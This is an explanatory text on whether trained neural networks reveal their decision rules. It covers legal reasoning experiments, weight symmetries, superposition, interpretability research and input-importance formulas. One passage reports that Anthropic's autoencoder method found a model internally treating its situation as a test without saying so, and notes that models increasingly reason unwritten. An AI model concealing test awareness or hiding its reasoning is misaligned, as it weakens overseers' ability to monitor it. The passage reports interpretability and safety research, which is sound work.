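Bench-Capon tested whether someone who didn't know the rule could have found the missing conditions. The raw weights did not show that sex mattered more than some of the noise variables. He also trained a reversed network, which took entitlement as its input and produced the claimant's details as outputs, expecting outputs far from 0.5 to indicate the details that mattered. The output for being a spouse was 0.995, but two of the noise variables ranked above sex. Distance and patient type stayed near 0.5 because any value of either can qualify when paired with the right value of the other. A reversed network also seems to describe the typical successful claimant rather than the rule inside the original network.

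### Test sets that isolate one condition

Nearly thirty years later, Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment with modern software in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021). They used training sets of 2,400 and 50,000 cases and ran everything 50 times. They also turned Bench-Capon's check on age into a proper test set of 40,000 claimants who all met the other five conditions, so that only age and sex decided the answer. A second set did the same for distance and patient type. The idea comes from unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program on inputs whose correct output they know.

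The table gives the percentage of correct answers for networks with one hidden layer. "Mixed" training cases are like Bench-Capon's first set, in which refused claimants often fail several conditions. In "single-failure" cases, refused claimants fail exactly one condition.

| Training cases | Mixed test | Single-failure test | Age and sex test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
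| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 mixed | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

A network that accepted everybody would score 50% on the distance test, so the networks in the first row had learned essentially nothing about distance. They had probably learned some of the other conditions badly too. A network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored two would score 83% on the single-failure test, but these networks scored only 72%.

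Twenty times as much data of the same kind helped, but much less than changing the kind of data. Doing both almost eliminated the problem and moved the age thresholds to the correct values, 60 and 65. At either dataset size, the networks with the worse rule scored slightly higher on the mixed test, so an analyst who chose between the networks by that score would have picked the wrong one.

Steging and colleagues also tried a simplified benefit with only the age and distance conditions and no noise. Networks trained on mixed cases now learned both conditions almost perfectly. This may be because a refused claimant could fail at most two conditions or because the noise was gone, but the experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which.

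Their third domain was actual Dutch law on when someone must compensate another person for damage. Ten yes-or-no facts decide the matter, which makes 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on samples from all of these were almost always right. Networks trained on only 500 cases still scored 98% to 99% on the general test, but they had trouble with imputability, the requirement that the act can be attributed to the person. They scored 91% to 94% on a test set built around this requirement, but the act was imputable in 87.5% of those cases. When it was not, the networks usually imposed the duty to pay anyway. Steging and colleagues put the error rate for these non-imputable acts at 87.5%, although their accuracy figures imply a rate between a half and three quarters.

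Explanation software can find some of these faults without special test sets, but it can miss others. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, applied two popular programs, SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to an answer. For the network trained on 2,400 mixed cases, SHAP gave sex, distance and patient type little or no importance, which correctly exposed the problem. For the network trained on 50,000 mixed cases, SHAP correctly rated distance and patient type as important, but this did not reveal that the network was using them wrongly. It got only 64% on the distance test.

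In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij later applied the method to invented cases about the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Legal experts had written the rule, which has five issues that depend on 32 facts. The networks were scored by a correlation with the correct verdicts, multiplied by 100. They scored 99.5 overall, but 93.1 and 94.9 on the separate test sets for the two most complicated issues. Retraining on cases in which only one issue failed raised these two scores to 98.3 and 99.1, and also raised the overall score. The retrained networks generally kept their advantage when some facts were missing, or when up to about 30% of the facts were wrong.

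### Predicting real court decisions

Legal judgment prediction models, which forecast how a court will decide, usually read text instead of a list of facts. This gives them many more chances to be right for a bad reason. *Knowledge is Power* (2022) describes a case in which Legal-BERT, a language network trained on legal documents, switched from predicting no violation to predicting violations of five articles because an opening square bracket was missing.

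A subtler problem is that courts publish their account of the facts after they have decided. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) found signs that the decision had influenced the description of the facts. If so, a model may be picking up the outcome from the description itself. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much this matters in the UK Employment Tribunal, using short summaries of the facts in 33,158 claims. They scored predictions on a scale to 100 that gives equal weight to wins, losses and other outcomes. The best model scored 62, and two legal experts who saw the same summaries scored about 51.

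A language model then marked 200 of the 5,000 three-word phrases that the best model used because they seemed to give the result away, such as "claimant failed to". A simple linear model given only those 200 phrases scored 56, which still beat the experts. But deleting them from the test cases lowered the full model's score only from 62.3 to 60.9, and a model retrained without them scored 61.6. The giveaway phrases are therefore almost sufficient for the full model's score but hardly necessary, because the clues overlap so much, as with the welfare benefit, that removing some of them barely lowers the score.

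However, the retrained model may not rely on legally relevant facts. A law professor who judged a sample of 30 phrases agreed with the language model on only 53% of them. One of the 200 phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", looks more like the name of a type of claim than a leaked result. Other phrases that do leak the result may have gone undetected.

Another way to test a model is to change a fact that ought to change the answer. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this with short criminal cases, for example by turning an intentional act into a negligent one. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its answer when it should and 0.69 for naming the correct statutes. The second score is more informative, because a model can change its answer to another wrong one. The scores rose to 0.84 and 0.77 when the model worked inside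 a system that translated the statutes into formal rules and used a logic program to check them.

Language models can also fail when the rule is in the question. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, generated puzzles in which one witness makes a statement, a second calls the first a liar, a third calls the second a liar, and so on. Each puzzle included the rule that witnesses should be believed unless there is testimony that they are lying. GPT-4o-mini was right 54% of the time on simple chains of this kind, where always answering yes would have scored 52%. It is a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models. A computer can generate new puzzles with known answers, so a model cannot have memorised them.

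### Why the method is hard to use on a real judge

All these tests require someone who knows the correct rule. In the welfare experiments, researchers generated the cases from the rule, while for Article 6, experts had to write the rule down. Steging and colleagues admit that anyone who has the complete rule would do better to use it directly, because it would be more accurate than the network and easier to explain.

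The analyst studying the loan officer has only the files. A test set that varies the postcode would confirm that it has no effect in the example network, but whether the network should ignore the postcode depends on whether the officer does.

The analyst could ask the officer to score some invented applicants, and these new judgments would take the place of the known rule. This might work well with three cues and a patient officer. But 12 yes-or-no cues give 4,096 combinations, so the analyst would have to guess which ones were worth asking about. Some of the invented applicants would also be unlike anyone the officer had met, and the officer might judge them differently from real ones. The method can't be used with a court, because a court will not rule on invented cases.

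An expert who cannot state the whole rule may still be sure of one part of it. Doctors, for example, were sure that a model was wrong to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Knowing one part is enough to build a test set, and a network that fails the test has the wrong rule, however accurate it is otherwise. Passing is much weaker evidence that the rule is right, because the test covers only the conditions that somebody thought of. Bench-Capon could see that age and distance were missing because he had put those conditions in the rule himself.

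## Why do the trained weights not show the reasons?

When Bench-Capon examined the raw weights of his welfare networks, he could not tell that a claimant's sex mattered more than some of the noise. A computer needs only the weights and the claimant's details to produce an answer, but several things make it hard for a person to read reasons from the weights. Some are peculiar to networks, while others come from the judge's rule or from the files and would arise with any kind of model.

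### A cue's influence runs along several paths

In the example network, postcode's two paths to the score cancel. The weights are 1 and 2 on the path through h2, and 1 and −2 on the path through h3. All four are nonzero, and the two leading out of postcode are as large as the weight from income into h1, so an analyst who looked at any one of them would think postcode mattered.

Multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the products gives the right answer here, 1×2 + 1×(−2) = 0, but this method ignores the biases. (Olden's formula uses this method, and Garson's does something similar with the sizes of the weights.) Suppose h3 were max(0, x3 − 0.5), with every connection weight unchanged. The products would still add up to zero, but the score would rise by one point as the postcode rating went from 0 to 0.5, and the two paths would cancel only after that.

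Further training does not change the postcode weights. The example network already gives the officer's score on every file, so the error and every gradient are 0.

The number of paths grows quickly as networks get larger. With two hidden layers of ten units each, every cue has 100 paths to the output, and how much each path contributes to the output depends on which units are active for that applicant. Researchers call the result a distributed representation, in which many units together represent one thing and each unit helps represent several. Backpropagation tends to produce this because it adjusts all the weights together to reduce one total error, without assigning any cue to a particular unit.

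### Different weights can give identical scores

Double the weights and the bias going into h1, and halve the weight coming out:

2·max(0, 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2) = 4·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

The weight on income has gone from 1 to 2, but no applicant's score has changed. The scores would also stay the same if we multiplied by 1,000 instead and divided the output weight by 1,000. The analyst therefore can't interpret the size of the income weight without also looking at the weight that follows it.

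*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's answers the same. Scaling works for max(0, ·) but not for tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the answers do stay the same if the signs of a tanh unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights are flipped. Units in a layer can also swap places if their weights move with them. A hidden layer of eight different tanh units has 8! = 40,320 possible orders and 2^8 = 256 combinations of signs, so 10,321,920 sets of weights produce the same function.

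That number overstates the problem. The order of the units is only labelling, and a sign flip or a rescaling doesn't change the product of the weights along a path (1×4 = 2×2), so an analyst can allow for all of this.

Other rewritings are more troublesome because they change what the units appear to be for. Here is another network with three hidden units:

g1 = max(0, x1)

g2 = max(0, x2)

g3 = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2)

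y = 4·g1 + 4·g2 + 4·g3 − 4

| Income x1 | Low debt x2 | 4·g1 | 4·g2 | 4·g3 | Score y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

For cues between 0 and 1, this network gives the same scores as the example network, because max(0, z) always equals z + max(0, −z). But its weights seem to describe a different officer, who gives up to 4 points for steady income and up to 4 for low debt, adds 4 to help applicants who have neither, and then takes 4 off everybody. In the original network, a single unit detects applicants who are strong on both. No file could help the analyst choose between these descriptions, because the two networks give the same score for any file.

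Researchers do not fully know how common such rewritings are. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes reordering and scaling as symmetries of every fully connected ReLU network, meaning one whose units use max(0, ·), but says it was unknown when these are the only symmetries. Networks of different sizes can also produce the same outputs. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) connects this with pruning, the removal of parts of a trained network. Pruning h2 and h3 from the example network would change no scores and leave the analyst less to read.

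A small network can also be cleaned up more systematically. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) worked out what stays fixed when a network with one hidden layer undergoes any of a long catalogue of symmetries. For units that use max(0, ·), the method groups units by their boundary, the set of inputs at which a unit's weighted sum is zero. The analyst multiplies the length of each unit's incoming weights (the square root of the sum of their squares, bias included) by its output weight, then adds up the results within each group. Two networks are equivalent under the catalogue if these totals agree for every boundary and the leftover straight-line parts agree too.

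For h1, the boundary is x1 + x2 = 1 and the total is √3 × 4, or about 6.9. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one gives the same total, 2√3 × 2. The two postcode units share the boundary x3 = 0, and their total is 1×2 + 1×(−2) = 0. Theiss and colleagues call such a set of units a zero group. An analyst who did this arithmetic would find that postcode has no effect, without testing any applicants.

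They also showed that choosing the version with the smallest weights removes much of the ambiguity. In the example network, the squares of all the weights and biases add up to 29. In the smallest equivalent version, they add up to about 13.9, and the postcode weights are all zero. This gives some theoretical support for shrinking weights during training, as Rumelhart and colleagues did to make their family-tree network easier to interpret. However, the result covers only networks with one hidden layer, and even the smallest-weight version of a network with sixty units could be very hard to follow.

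### A cue's weight can depend on the other cues

Even in the tidied network, no single weight gives the effect of income on the score. If x1 + x2 is above 1, each extra 0.1 of income adds 0.4 to the score. If it is below 1, the same increase adds nothing until the total reaches 1. The connection from income into h1 has a weight of 1 in both cases.

A larger network can have many more such regions. Eight units using max(0, ·) on three cues can divide the possible applicants into as many as 93 groups, each with its own linear equation. The cue weights in each equation are easy to read, but the analyst would have up to 93 sets of them and would still have to work out which equation applied to each applicant.

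This problem comes from the interaction in the officer's rule, not from the network. A linear regression avoids it only by reporting an average.

### Correlated cues leave the files unable to decide

Suppose the applicants in the bank's files with steady income are exactly those with low debt, so x1 and x2 are always equal, and each is either 0 or 1. Then 4·x1, 4·x2 and the "both" rule all give 4 to the same applicants and 0 to the rest. An officer who never reads the debt figures would produce the same files as one who never reads the income figures.

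Regression has the same problem. Any b1 and b2 that add up to 4 fit these files perfectly, including 14 and −10, so least squares has no unique answer. When the two cues are highly correlated but not identical, there is a unique answer, but the estimated weights are imprecise. A correlation of 0.9 between the cues makes the standard error of each weight about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and a correlation of 0.99 makes it about 7 times as large. An analyst can see this imprecision in the standard errors, but training a network in the ordinary way doesn't produce an equivalent measure.

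In backpropagation, the correction to the weight from income into a hidden unit is some quantity multiplied by x1, and the correction to the weight from debt is the same quantity multiplied by x2. If x1 = x2 on every file, the two corrections are always equal. So if the random starting weights are 0.3 on income and 0.1 on debt, income's weight will stay 0.2 above debt's however long training lasts. The analyst might take that gap as a sign that the officer cares more about income, but the gap existed before training began. A penalty on large weights would gradually close it, but the equal weights would then be a result of the penalty.

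More files of the same kind do not help. The analyst needs an applicant with steady income and heavy debt, for whom 4·x1 gives a 4 and the other two formulas give a 0. The analyst also needs an applicant with the opposite combination, to separate 4·x2 from the "both" rule. Even a complete account of the network's workings would not help, because it could establish that the network computes 4·x1 and the officer might still be using debt.

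### Training again can give a different model

Training the same network twice on the same files, from different random starting weights, usually produces two different sets of weights. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* notes that such networks tend to be far apart in their weights but similar in the functions they express, and cites work suggesting that many are close once their units are matched up. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, describe Git Re-Basin, a method that reorders one network's units to line up with another's so that the two can be merged.

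Some differences do not disappear in this way. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units on XOR, a classic puzzle whose answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. Training from random starting weights produced six distinct networks in two families. All six solved the puzzle, but the two families computed different functions. Similarly, the three formulas for the loan officer agree when the cues are zeros and ones but disagree about an applicant at 0.75 on both cues.

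Many models can predict about equally well yet imply that different variables matter. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. In one of his examples, an analyst wants the best regression using five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and several will often fit nearly as well as the best. Breiman had also trained a neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on the test data.

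The Rashomon effect also occurs in regression when the analyst has to decide which cues to include, but the analyst at least knows that he or she made a choice. Once the list of cues is fixed, least squares gives the same answer every time, provided the cues are not perfectly correlated. With a network, the solution depends partly on the random starting weights.

Training twenty networks and keeping only the findings that recur is therefore much safer than trusting one. If income and debt interact in all twenty, the interaction is probably not an accident of the starting weights, but it could still be an accident of the files. All three of Bench-Capon's original networks ignored distance, and an analyst who relied on their agreement would have wrongly concluded that distance did not matter.

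### What changes in a large network

The networks behind chatbots and image recognition have the same difficulties on a much greater scale. Researchers have long suspected that these networks are also hard to interpret because many of their units seem to respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has units.

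A small case shows how that is possible. Suppose a bigger loan network has to register three rare warning signs using two units that can take negative values. It could use these settings:

| Warning sign | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Past bankruptcy | 1 | 0 |
| Missing signature | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| False address | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a false address, a later unit multiplies the first unit's value by −0.5 and the second's by −0.87, and adds the results. The sum is about 1 if the address is false and −0.5 if only one of the other signs is present, and max(0, ·) turns the −0.5 into 0. The same method works for the other two signs. It fails if all three occur together, because the values then add up to zero and the network detects none of them. Superposition is therefore practical only for features that rarely occur together. It also makes the units hard for an analyst to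 interpret, since the first unit's value would go up for bankrupts and down for people who forgot to sign.

The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that units can respond to several features even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. For example, two units could store two features if one feature raised both units and the other raised one and lowered the other. Each unit would then respond to both features.

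The same post reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 units of an older model, GPT-2. Only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%, accounted for more than half of the variation in how active the unit was. This result long discouraged people from reading units one at a time.

Nick Cammarata, who had worked on that effort at OpenAI and is now at the startup Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that the pessimism was largely a mistake. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* discusses a unit in an image-recognition network that had become the standard example of arbitrary mixing because it responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), he now thinks the unit detects a V-shaped outline, since it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames. Other units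 seem to have started with one pattern and added related ones during training. One unit in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata used current AI tools to help examine a random sample of 500 units from GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning (Hindustan Times, *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, 2026). In a second audit, which he called preliminary, he estimated about 90% for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, counting the positive and negative sides of each unit separately.

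The 1.7% and 90% figures for readable units can't be compared directly, because they come from different models and different tests. The blogger thezvi made this point in *I Can See Everything*, while welcoming the work as an important update. An explanation can be right about a unit's main meaning and still predict its activity badly. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning was too loose and, according to IBTimes UK, that the work did not change the overall picture much.

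Nanda also worried, the Hindustan Times reported, that knowing some of what a unit does does not guarantee a complete picture, because the unit may do something quite different in combination with others. The rewritten loan network supports this concern. Its units have very simple meanings (steady income, low debt, and weakness on both), but someone who knew only those meanings would not guess that an applicant with steady income and heavy debt gets no loan. That result comes from the −4 at the output, which is not part of any unit.

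### Reverse-engineering large networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network operates by studying its units and weights. Some of its methods work on small networks and on parts of large ones, but nobody has fully explained how a leading language model works. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many other institutions reviewed the field's unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

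Two of the largest teams have since adopted less ambitious goals. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's group was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means working on particular safety problems where progress can be measured. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of Lindsey's practical reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems.

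One newer approach translates a network's internal activity, rather than its weights, into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a language model. One turns a list of internal activity values into a short description, and the other tries to recover the values from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for recovering them accurately. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

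Training rewards a description for letting the second copy recover the numbers, but doesn't directly reward it for being true, so training might produce wording that works for the two copies but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with independent methods. They also found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, for example about a user's occupation when it could be inferred from the conversation.

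## Can each input's importance be calculated from the weights?

Several formulas reduce a network's weights to one number per cue, which is what judgment analysts want. They need no further training and take seconds to apply, but the two best-known are unreliable. One ranks the loan officer's postcode first, when the correct value is zero. The other correctly gives it zero but fails on other networks that are just as simple.

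### Garson's algorithm

David Garson published the older of the two formulas in the magazine *AI Expert* in 1991. It was designed for a network with one hidden layer, and it ignores the biases and the signs of the weights.

1. For each hidden unit, divide the size of each incoming weight by the total size of all its incoming weights. This gives each cue a share of the unit.
2. Multiply the shares by the size of the unit's output weight.
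3. Add up each cue's results over all the hidden units.
4. Divide by the total for all cues, to get percentages.

Here is the calculation for the example network:

| Hidden unit | Size of output weight | Income x1 | Low debt x2 | Postcode x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 4 | ½ × 4 = 2 | ½ × 4 = 2 | 0 |
| h2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| h3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Total | | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Importance | | 25% | 25% | 50% |

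Garson's algorithm ranks the postcode as the most important input, even though it has no effect on the score. The postcode's two paths to the score contribute +2 and −2, which cancel, but the algorithm drops the signs and adds 2 and 2. Kingston, Maier and Lambert point out in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction* that the algorithm raises an input's importance when its effects oppose each other, when it should lower it.

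Kingston and colleagues also print a different formula under Garson's name. They multiply each incoming weight by the output weight before dividing by the total within each hidden unit. For h1, income gets 4 / (4 + 4) = ½, and so does debt. The output weight of 4 cancels because it is in both the top and bottom of the fraction. Postcode gets 1 from h2 and 1 from h3, so the totals for income, debt and postcode are ½, ½ and 2, or about 17%, 17% and 67%. If h1's output weight were 400, income and debt would move the score a hundred times as much, but these percentages would not change.

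Both versions appear in published papers. Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, give the one in the table and remark that Garson put more emphasis on the output weights, which would make no sense if those weights cancelled. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* uses the same version. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* gives the multiply-first formula and then simplifies it to one with no output weights, and *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally Bonded SRP Composites* gives only the simplified form. Readers therefore have to check an article's equation to find out how its "Garson importance" was calculated.

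In networks that use max(0, ·), the version in the table can also give different percentages when the scores are unchanged. Doubling the weights and bias going into h1 and halving its output weight leaves every applicant's score the same. But the shares of ½ are now multiplied by 2 instead of 4, so the totals become 1, 1 and 4, and the percentages become 17%, 17% and 67%. Using a factor of 100 instead of 2 would give postcode about 99%. The multiply-first version is unaffected by this rescaling, but it changes if we replace h1 with two identical units that each have an output weight of 2. The scores stay the same, but the percentages become 25%, 25% and 50%.

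### The connection-weight method

Julian Olden and Donald Jackson proposed keeping the signs. In their method, a cue's importance is the sum, over all hidden units, of its incoming weight times the unit's output weight. For the example network this gives

income: 1 × 4 = 4

low debt: 1 × 4 = 4

postcode: 1 × 2 + 1 × (−2) = 0

These numbers are right, and neither rescaling h1 nor splitting it in two would change them. There is also good reason to expect the method to work on simple problems. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* explains that if the units pass on their weighted sums without applying a nonlinear function, the network is a linear model, and multiplying the weights through gives its coefficients.

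With nonlinear units, the method can miss a cue entirely, as it would miss postcode if h3 had a bias of −0.5. A simpler case has one cue and two hidden units:

y = 3·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 0.5)

The connection-weight method gives x an importance of 1 × 3 + 1 × (−3) = 0. But the output rises from 0 to 1.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1.5. This case is realistic, because a lender who cares about income only up to a certain level would produce a curve like this.

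In networks that use max(0, ·), the sum of products is the slope of the output where every hidden unit is above zero. Here, that is the region where x is above 0.5 and the curve is flat. In the example network, it covers applicants whose income and debt ratings add up to more than 1. The method gives the right numbers for those applicants but no information about the rest.

The answer can therefore depend on how a network happens to arrange its units. The rewritten loan network, which had one unit for income, one for low debt and one for weakness on both, gives every applicant the same score as the example network. Its connection weights are

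income: 1 × 4 + (−1) × 4 = 0

low debt: 1 × 4 + (−1) × 4 = 0

postcode: 0

So the method finds two important cues in one network and none in the other. Oddly, Garson's algorithm correctly assigns 50% of the importance each to income and debt in the rewritten network.

Mak and Blanning had already identified that a cue's effect on the output also depends on the slope of each hidden unit, which both formulas leave out. The slope is how much the unit's output changes when its weighted sum changes. They estimated it for each unit by averaging over the training cases, then multiplied it into each path. If applicants are spread evenly over all values of income and debt, h1 is above zero for half of them, so its average slope is ½. Income and debt then get 4 × ½ = 2 each, and postcode still gets 0. The rewritten network also gives 4 × 1 − 4 × ½ = 2 for both income and debt. The curve that levels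 off gets 3 × 1 − 3 × ½ = 1.5, which is exactly how far it rises.

The correction works because it measures the average effect of a small change in the cue. But it requires the files as well as the weights, and opposite effects can cancel out in the average. A cue that raises the score for half the applicants and lowers it equally for the others would get an importance of zero.

### The randomisation test

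A network trained on a limited number of files gives some weight to useless cues by accident. Olden and Jackson therefore added a significance test in 2002, and Kingston and colleagues used a variation of it. For the loan officer, it would go like this:

1. Train a network on the real files and record each cue's connection weight.
2. Shuffle the officer's scores, so that each applicant gets somebody else's.
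3. Train a new network on the shuffled files and record the connection weights again.
4. Repeat the shuffling and training many times.
5. Count a cue as significant if its real connection weight exceeds 95% of the weights it got from shuffled scores.

Kingston and colleagues also used the test to remove insignificant inputs and hidden units, retraining after each round. They tried it on an artificial series of numbers, each of which depended on the numbers one, four and nine steps earlier, plus noise:

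x(t) = 0.3·x(t−1) − 0.6·x(t−4) − 0.5·x(t−9) + noise

The network started with five hidden units and the previous 15 numbers as inputs. After seven rounds of backpropagation training, the test had kept only the three correct inputs and removed all the hidden units. Removing the hidden units was also correct because the rule is linear. The final weights were 0.27, −0.69 and −0.57. A different training method, which searches from many starting points at once, got a similar result in four rounds.

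The weights were a less reliable guide to importance in the intermediate networks. One network that still had all 15 inputs and two hidden units had an error of 0.542, slightly better than the 0.544 of the correct three-input network. Its two largest connection weights, 3.498 and 3.530, belonged to the numbers 12 and 13 steps back, which the rule did not use. The largest weight for an input the rule did use was 1.344.

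Kingston and colleagues took this to mean that the network had learned the wrong relationship. They may be right, but they also report that the two networks' outputs nearly overlapped when plotted. If the irrelevant inputs had influenced the output more than twice as strongly as the real ones, the plots should have looked quite different. It seems at least as likely that the weights were a misleading measure of each input's influence, for instance because one hidden unit was on a nearly flat part of its curve, where even large weights have little effect.

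The test cannot correct errors in the formula it relies on. If a cue affects the score but has a connection weight of zero, it would look insignificant no matter how many times the analyst shuffled the scores.

### Comparisons of the methods

Ecologists did much of the early testing, because they were using networks to predict outcomes such as fish populations and wanted to know which features of a habitat mattered. *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models* (De Oña and Garrido, 2014) reviews this work. When Olden and Jackson applied several methods to one set of ecological data in 2002, the importance assigned to each input depended on the method. A year later, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven methods in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, also using real ecological data. They preferred partial derivatives,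 which measure how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly, and ranked the classical stepwise method last. But nobody knew the true importance of the inputs, so the comparison could not show which method was accurate.

Olden, Joy and Death responded in 2004 with *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, which tested the methods on simulated data in which the inputs' true order of importance was known. Only the connection-weight method consistently ranked all the inputs correctly, and its rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's algorithm, the one ecologists used most, scored lowest.

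Later simulations gave different results. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007) found in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* that randomising each input in turn did at least as well as the connection-weight method. Fischer (2015) argued in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables* that most earlier comparisons shared methodological flaws. In a new simulation designed to avoid them, Garson's algorithm beat the connection-weight method on every sample.

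The small networks above suggest how both results could be true. Garson's algorithm goes wrong when the effects of a cue's paths cancel, as postcode's do, while the connection-weight method goes wrong when only the products of the weights cancel, as with the curve that levels off. Which formula performs better in a simulation may therefore depend largely on which kind of relationship the researchers built into it.

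A test on linear data is particularly weak, because an analyst who expected a simple weighted sum could have used regression. *Variable importance in neural networks* (2013), a post on Marcus Beck's blog R is my friend, describes a version of Garson's algorithm that keeps the signs. Beck generated 10,000 cases in which the outcome was a weighted sum of eight inputs plus noise, trained one network, and found that the importance values resembled the true weights. He concluded that the method was certainly giving reliable information, but also suggested trying it on data with curves and interactions. That would be a more useful test.

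### Two tests on human judgments

Mak and Blanning asked 36 MBA students, who had four years of work experience on average, to judge when a company should launch a new product. They described each case with seven cues. Two kinds of regression-like model and a method that sorts cases by their most informative cues all ranked expected growth in demand first and the company's market position second. All three formulas based on the network's weights ranked market position first. Garson's algorithm ranked the company's financial strength second, while the other two ranked the cost of developing the market second.

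Mak and Blanning thought the network might differ because it was nonlinear, but said the reasons were unclear. One clue is that a strong market position counted in favour of a launch in one hidden unit, which responded to dominant but financially weak companies, and against it in another, which responded to rich newcomers. If the students did think about these two types of company separately, no single ranking would describe their judgments well. But nobody knew the students' rule, so the study cannot show which ranking was closer to it.

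De Oña and Garrido used a larger set of judgments. In 2007, 858 bus passengers around Granada, Spain, rated the overall quality of the service and 12 aspects of it, such as frequency and cleanliness. The researchers trained 50 networks on these ratings, all with six hidden units and different only in their random starting weights. Most of the networks predicted the overall rating to within about 5% on average. Yet when the researchers calculated importance using connection weights or partial derivatives, the same aspect could get anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the network.

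Averaging over the 50 networks helped a lot. Connection weights, partial derivatives and two methods based on changing the inputs then all ranked frequency first, speed second and information third. The percentages still varied by method. With frequency set at 100%, the importance of cleanliness was 3%, 7%, 27% or 44%.

De Oña and Garrido suggest asking an expert which method's figures look closest to what one would expect. This is understandable, but figures chosen this way cannot then be evidence for the expert's expectations.

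### What "importance" means

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "importance." Warren Sarle, a statistician who worked at the software company SAS, distinguished causal importance, which is how much the output changes when an input changes, from predictive importance, which is how much worse the predictions get without that input. An input can have causal importance but no predictive importance. Suppose the income and debt ratings are equal in every file. An analyst could drop income and train a network that computes 4·max(0, 2·x2 − 1), which would give every file the same score as the original network. Income would then have no predictive importance, but in the original network, raising its rating from 0 to 1 for somebody with low debt would still add 4 points.

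*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) makes a related distinction between shuffling an input in a fitted model and measures that approximate refitting the model without it. Even ordinary regression has several rival measures of importance. Groemping (2015) reviews several, including Hoffman's relative weights, and assumes for much of the discussion that the model has no interactions.

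Formulas that use only the weights cannot determine each input's importance, because they contain no information about how the cues vary or correlate. Their results also depend on the units of measurement. If the bank recorded income from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, income's weight into h1 would have to be 0.01 to give the same scores, and its connection weight would fall from 4 to 0.04.

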